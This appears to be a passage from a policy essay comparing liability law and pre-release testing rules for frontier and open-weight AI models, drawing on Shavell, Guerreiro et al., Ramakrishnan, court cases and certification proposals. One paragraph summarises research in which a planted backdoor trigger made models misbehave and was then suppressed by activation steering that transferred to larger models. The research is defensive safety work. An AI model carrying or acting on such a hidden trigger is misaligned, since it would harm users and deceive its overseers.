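Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden danger that would cause $10 billion of harm once the weights were public. If six months of hosted use had a 60 per cent chance of revealing the danger, the delay would prevent $300 million of expected harm. The delay would be worthwhile if it cost people who needed the weights $30 million a month, or $180 million in all. But if another open model already had the same dangerous ability, the delay would prevent almost no harm.

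Hosted use can also miss risks that would appear once the weights are released. Filters may hide what the model could do without them, and criminals may wait for the weights because the developer can monitor a hosted service. The developer would still need to test a copy with its safeguards removed.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a version in which frontier developers would get protection from antitrust law if they promised to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent experts had evaluated the risks. Developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. It would not cover claims for injuries. The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow, because each must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal a company's secrets.

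### Smaller companion models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to publish a smaller version of each frontier model one to three months after the frontier model's release. The small model would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent as many parameters (adjustable values), be trained on the same data, and learn from the large model's answers. Researchers could use it to develop safety techniques while the frontier weights stayed private. The developer would have to check the small model for misuse risks before publishing it.

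Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that the cost would be $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, including three years of hosting, or about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model.

Their case depends on safety techniques still working when researchers transfer them from a small model to a large one. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave. They suppressed the behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters by adjusting its internal activity, then transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. In another experiment, adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion.

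These results are encouraging, but the largest jump is eightfold, whereas a companion model at 5 per cent of the original's size would be 20 times smaller, and one at 0.5 per cent 200 times smaller. Small models may also lack the abilities that make frontier models dangerous, such as planning a long attack, in which case researchers could not use them to study those dangers directly.

Meta has taken a similar approach, though no law requires it to. It keeps its advanced Muse Wonder model closed, and in August 2026 it published Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. Such models are useful to businesses and researchers, but they would not satisfy a user who wants to run a frontier model privately.

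### Liability for dangers known at release

A legislature could also make open-weight developers liable only for dangers they knew about, or should have discovered, when they published the weights. For example, a developer that found its model could attack hospital networks and published it anyway would be liable for resulting attacks, but not for harm from an ability that no reasonable test could have revealed and that the model gained only through a tool invented two years later.

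This would make an open developer's risk easier to estimate and insure. It would also put most of the legal pressure on the developer before release, when it can still change its mind. But the rule would need the words "should have discovered", because a developer liable only for what it actually knew could protect itself by running fewer tests. The law would have to specify a minimum set of tests, including tests on copies of the model with the refusals removed, and require the developer to keep the results.

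Victims would bear the losses from every danger that the tests missed. Weil's argument for strict liability is strongest in that situation, since ordinary care did not prevent the harm. A legislature that accepted his argument could keep strict liability for catastrophes and limit smaller claims to known dangers. It could also borrow SB 1047's exclusion for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. If that exclusion covered abilities as well as information, it would protect a developer whose model added nothing to what criminals could already download.

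## Using liability and pre-release rules together

A legislature could combine liability with pre-release rules by making open-weight developers liable for dangers that required tests would have revealed. It could also require tests and still let victims sue after an accident, or require tests and protect developers from lawsuits if their models pass.

### Shavell's four questions

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four questions for choosing between liability and safety regulation, in a paper called *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*:

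- Does the company or the regulator know more about the risk?
- Could the company pay for all the harm it might cause?
- Might it escape being sued?
- What does each system cost to run?

Liability works better when the company knows more about the risks than the regulator does, because it lets the company choose its own precautions. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, since courts act only after an injury, while officials have to check every company. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm or when its victims might never sue.

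A frontier developer knows far more than any official about how it trained its model, how the model did in tests and what users ask it. Outside experts also depend on the developers. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of these companies founded many of the independent groups that test models, may still own shares in the companies, and need a developer's permission to examine its model. This advantage in knowledge favours liability, but less than it would for a familiar product, because when a model gains a new ability, its developer may not understand the danger either, and officials may know more about weapons.

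The largest developers could pay damages for a death or for Hugging Face's clean-up, but almost none could pay for a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A developer's chance of escaping a suit varies just as much, since the parents in case A know which chatbot their child used, but the hospital in case D may never learn which model the gang ran.

Reviewing frontier models would cost the government fairly little, because few companies make them. If ten developers each released four models a year and each review cost $5 million, the total would be $200 million a year. Delaying users' access to the models would probably cost more than the reviews. Officials could not check every conversation that might lead to a case like A, so it is cheaper to let courts deal with the few that end in injury.

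Shavell's test therefore favours liability in case A and pre-release rules in case D or a catastrophe. The same model could be involved in all three, so a government that used only liability or only pre-release rules would handle some of the model's dangers badly.

Shavell also showed that the two systems can work better together when companies differ in ways a regulator cannot see. Suppose a rule requires two developers to test their models for four weeks, and eight more weeks would cost each of them $80 million. The extra weeks would prevent $20 million of expected harm from one developer's ordinary model, and $300 million from the other's unusual model, whose weaknesses only its own engineers suspect. If the regulator required both developers to test for the extra eight weeks, the net gain would be $160 million. If it required only four weeks but both developers had to pay for all the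 harm their models caused, only the developer of the unusual model would keep testing, and the net gain would be $220 million.

But a developer that expected to pay for only a quarter of the harm would have to spend $80 million to save $75 million, so it would stop after four weeks. The longer rule would then be better. So how strict the rule should be depends on how well liability works.

### A model of trials and release

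In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), three economists, compare liability with testing and approval. The version they revised in September 2024 has four steps:

1. A developer chooses how novel its system will be. A more novel system is more useful, but its potential harm is more uncertain.
2. The developer releases the system to everyone or tries it on a small group first.
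3. A trial narrows the uncertainty about harm without removing it.
4. The developer then releases the system if the benefit it expects is greater than the harm it expects, and otherwise withdraws it.

The developer and society count different harms. The developer wants to release the system when

v > h

but society gains from the release only when

v > (N + 1) × h

where v is the system's value to one user after subtracting any harm to that user, h is the expected harm that one person's use does to each person in society, and N is the number of households. The extra 1 is the developer, which suffers the harm too. The developer and society agree when h is very small or very large. In between, the developer releases systems that society would rather try first or withdraw.

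Suppose there are 99 households and one developer, and the system is worth $50 to each user. The system is equally likely to be harmless or to do $2 of harm to each of the 100 people for every person who uses it, so the expected harm is $100 per user. With no rule, the developer collects $50 per user, expects to suffer only $1 of harm per user itself, and releases the system to everyone at once, although the expected net loss to society is $50 per user. A small trial would be better if it revealed whether the system was harmful, because the developer could then release a harmless system and withdraw a harmful one, for an expected gain of $25 per user.

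A developer that had to pay for all the harm to the households would expect to pay $99 per user in damages and suffer $1 of harm itself. Its costs would match society's, so it would run the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues show that it would also choose the right degree of novelty.

That result depends on the developer being able to pay. In the paper's version with limited liability, a developer never pays more than its revenue. If the system in the example proved harmful, the developer would pay $50 per user instead of $198. It would expect to pay $25 and suffer $1 of harm itself. That total of $26 is less than the $50 it would earn, so it would skip the trial.

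The developer must also share society's view of the risk. If it thought the system had only a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, it would expect a cost of $20 per user and release the system at once, even if it could pay all the damages.

The model assumes that the developer can charge users the full value of the system and that nobody else benefits. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers collect only part of the benefit, so the objection does not apply in this model.

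Charging developers in advance for expected harm would overcome the problem of limited liability. In the example, a charge of $99 per user would take all the revenue, so the developer would not release the system untested. But when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk, the regulator can set exactly the right charge only if it knows what the developer believes. A developer could lower its charge by pretending to be more worried than it is.

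The economists therefore turn to a regulator that can require a trial and then approve or forbid release. This leads to the best decisions for society about a finished system, but it does not control how novel a system the developer builds. The developer would not believe a threat to reject any system that was too novel, because rejecting a finished system whose benefits exceeded its harms would make society worse off. Under some further assumptions, the developer would build a riskier system than society would choose.

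However, a trial can sometimes justify a more novel system, because the release can be stopped after a small trial. In one of their numerical examples, the best level of novelty for society is 0.16 if everyone must get the system at once and 10.7 if a trial comes first, while an unregulated developer chooses 0.6.

The paper's conclusions have changed between versions. An early abstract by Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo reports that neither approval nor compulsory testing is enough alone, but that compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers have limited liability. A likely reason is that tests keep the most harmful systems off the market, so the remaining harm is more often small enough for the developer to pay for.

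In the preprint of May 2026, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude that trials with approval achieve the best outcome. The developer in this version starts with a finished system, so the choice of novelty, which approval could not control, is no longer part of the model. The new version also lets the regulator choose the size of the trial. The chance of learning something is

chance = (number of users ÷ κ)^α

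where κ (kappa) is the number of users needed to be certain and α (alpha) is below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is one half, 100 users give a 10 per cent chance and 2,500 give a 50 per cent chance. A larger trial teaches more but also does more harm to outsiders, so the regulator limits its size. The paper cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's staged release of Mythos, as a real trial of this kind.

The argument for requiring approval depends partly on whose view of the risk is used. Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare using the regulator's view and assume that developers are more optimistic. If the developers were right, requiring approval would keep useful systems from the public. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm is proportional to the number of users, which does not fit case C, where the agents caused damage without any outside users.

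The preprint recommends liability where developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can trace the harm. It recommends trials and approval where developers and regulators disagree strongly about the risk, or where developers could not pay or victims could not prove their case. Shavell's conditions overlap with these but do not include developers' optimism. Insurance or ample funds would not correct that optimism, because a developer that expects no accident sees no reason to take precautions.

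### How liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for suing AI developers, but in his 2026 article he calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". It is inadequate because no developer could pay for the worst harms, and perverse because it can discourage a company from finding out what its model might do.

His argument begins with the evidence that testing creates. If a developer tests a model for a danger and finds it, the report can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test has no such report for lawyers to find.

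Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to study a new feature before launch. The feature has a one in four chance of being dangerous, in which case it would do $300 million of harm. Without the study, victims could prove only $10 million of that harm. If the study revealed the danger, the developer would cancel the feature, losing $60 million in profit but avoiding $10 million in damages. On average, the study would leave the developer $14.5 million worse off (a quarter of the $50 million net loss, plus the $2 million cost). The developer therefore has a financial reason not to do the study, even though society would gain $58 million on average.

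Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can order many of them to run tests or disclose hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because no comparable regulator exists and most of the expertise is inside the companies.

The need to prove causation can also affect how a developer releases its model. A hosted service keeps records that could connect the model to a crime, whereas a downloaded copy may leave none. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore publish the weights, even though that makes misuse more likely. Negligence law discourages this to some extent because a jury could find the decision to publish careless. Strict liability lacks this deterrent because it applies regardless of how careful the developer was.

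A company that has already caused a disaster may also take more risks while it waits for trial. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is certain to face a judgment of $80 billion. A reckless new project has a 10 per cent chance of earning $100 billion and a 90 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of harm. A healthy company that had to pay for that harm would refuse the project, because it would lose $8 billion on average. The developer facing judgment will be bankrupt unless the project succeeds, so its shareholders lose nothing more if it fails and keep $70 billion if it succeeds.

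One reply to Ramakrishnan is that tests also help a developer defend itself. In its answer to the *Raine* complaint, OpenAI relies on the testing it did before it released GPT-4o, including tests related to users' mental health. A jury may also find a developer careless for skipping an obvious test. The medical device makers that were sued filed more safety patents, which gives no sign that lawsuits made them stop looking for dangers.

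These replies are convincing for dangers that a jury would expect a developer to check. They are weaker for dangers nobody has studied, where the public most needs research, because a jury would not fault a developer for missing them and studying them would only create evidence against the developer.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that it removes one reason for developers to stay ignorant, since they must pay whether or not they knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan answers that developers would still want to avoid evidence of causation, and that evidence of bad conduct would still increase jury awards. He concludes that each rule makes the problem worse in one respect and better in another.

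He also suggests changes a legislature could make. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired independent evaluators, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer took.

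In the example of the $2 million study, an extra award of $60 million would make the study worthwhile if victims were sure to win. If they won only half the time, the award would have to exceed $126 million. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks while independent experts or officials check their work. If a test is compulsory, developers can't choose to stay ignorant, though they could still do the test badly.

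His own view has changed since 2024, when he argued in a *Wall Street Journal* article that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He still wants victims to be able to sue, so his argument supports adding pre-release rules to liability rather than replacing liability with them.

### Passing a test as evidence

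If developers must wait and run tests before releasing a model, courts or legislatures have to decide how passing those tests affects a later lawsuit. Under the usual American rule, a company can use its compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that it was careful, but the jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach to drug labels in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her about $7 million. The Supreme Court upheld the award, reasoning that the manufacturer was always responsible for its label and could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. It also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000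 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their products, especially as new risks appeared after approval.

That reasoning fits hosted AI models well, because their developers keep learning from users' conversations and can add a filter in a day. In the earlier example of two developers, the one with the unusual model would keep testing past the required four weeks, because passing would not protect it from liability for the $300 million of harm.

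The drawback is uncertainty. A developer could spend months on tests, satisfy the regulator and still lose in court if a jury disagreed with the experts. The fifty states could also reach different conclusions about the same model. Developers might respond by adding so many restrictions that their models became less useful.

### Immunity after approval

Federal law gives the makers of some medical devices much stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter, and the Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims about its safety. The statute forbids states from imposing device requirements that differ from the federal ones, and the Court treated a damages award as such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules.

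This protection depends on how closely the agency examines a device. The FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a typical approval of the riskiest devices but only about 20 hours on deciding whether a device was similar enough to an existing one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed a suit over a pacemaker that had received only the shorter review. By that logic, a developer that only waited 30 days before release would deserve no protection, because the agency might not have examined its model at all.

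Developers might gain immunity from lawsuits even if Congress did not intend it. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court overturned an award to a woman whose skin was severely injured by a generic painkiller. The Court reasoned that federal law did not let the manufacturer change the drug or its label, so the company could not have made the drug safer as state law required. If an AI statute barred developers from changing a reviewed model without permission, they could make the same argument. Congress could prevent this by allowing safety repairs at any time and stating that victims may still sue.

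A state can also grant immunity under its own law. In 1995 Michigan barred nearly all suits over FDA-approved drugs, with an exception for companies that had withheld required information from the agency. The state repealed the law in 2023. Such a rule gives companies certainty, but patients harmed by a risk the agency missed usually can't recover damages.

Full immunity from liability would remove the benefit of combining the two systems. In the example of two developers, the one with the unusual model would stop testing after four weeks, and society would lose the $220 million gain from further tests. Rogers's finding that injuries fell after some device makers lost a legal defence is also evidence against full immunity.

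### Safe harbours for certified developers

A safe harbour gives less protection than full immunity, and only to companies that meet its conditions. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed one for AI before he joined OpenAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers choose oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. If a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort liability when customers misused its models.

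Ball wants several of these bodies to compete, because he thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Like the auditors he later proposed, they would oversee the whole company. The scheme would be voluntary, so a developer could choose to remain under ordinary law.

The protection would apply most clearly in case B, where a criminal uses the model to hurt somebody else. It would not apply in case C, because no customer misused anything. In case A, it would depend on how the law defined misuse. OpenAI calls Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT "misuse", so a loosely worded law might protect a developer from the claims of a dead user's family. The law could avoid this by limiting the protection to intentional crimes against other people.

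California's SB 813 began with a similar plan. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have had the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026 after more than a year of amendments, so the original defence is better read as one possible design than as current California law.

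OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that is more generous to developers. As introduced in 2026, it would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Publishing reports is much easier than persuading a reviewer that a model is safe. The bill would also remove liability at roughly the level of harm where the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would impose strict liability.

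### Whether a shield rewards safety

Supporters of safe harbours argue that a definite reward can change behaviour more than a distant threat. A developer knows what a certificate costs and what it protects against, but can only guess what a jury will decide years later. A safe harbour also reduces the problem that Ramakrishnan describes, because testing a model gives the developer a defence as well as creating evidence against it. If Congress will not pass compulsory rules, a voluntary scheme may also persuade some developers to accept outside supervision they would otherwise refuse.

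Critics reply that a company will do only what the certificate requires. The reviewer may overlook a danger, or users may discover one after it issues the certificate. Private certifiers also have a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky mortgage securities paid for their ratings. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers, and the government could withdraw a careless certifier's authority. But officials would need enough expertise to notice the carelessness, and private certification is partly meant to make up for the government's lack of expertise.

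If developers are as optimistic as the economists' model assumes, those that expect no lawsuits will do little to gain protection from them, so a voluntary safe harbour may fail to attract the companies that underestimate their risks most. It will also attract fewer companies if victims seldom win. Stronger liability would make a safe harbour more valuable, which is a reason to settle the liability rules first.

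The strength of each side's case depends on what a developer must do to earn protection from liability. SB 3444 comes close to granting immunity for paperwork alone, because a developer could qualify by publishing reports about a poorly tested model. Ball's plan requires more, but its value would depend on the standard of care the private bodies enforced.

A legislature could also give a smaller reward, such as a presumption that a certified developer was careful. A victim could overcome that presumption with evidence that the developer ignored a known danger. Alternatively, the certificate could protect the developer only from punitive damages, and only for risks it had fully reported to the reviewer. Victims could then still recover their losses, and reporting honestly would carry less legal risk for the developer. The developer might still avoid studies that could prove causation, so this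 would work best alongside compulsory tests.

Any protection from liability should also be limited to the dangers the reviewer examined. If the NSA spends 30 days checking whether a model can help people attack computer networks or make weapons, a good result is relevant to a suit over a cyberattack, but it gives a court no reason to dismiss a claim that the same model encouraged a teenager to kill himself.
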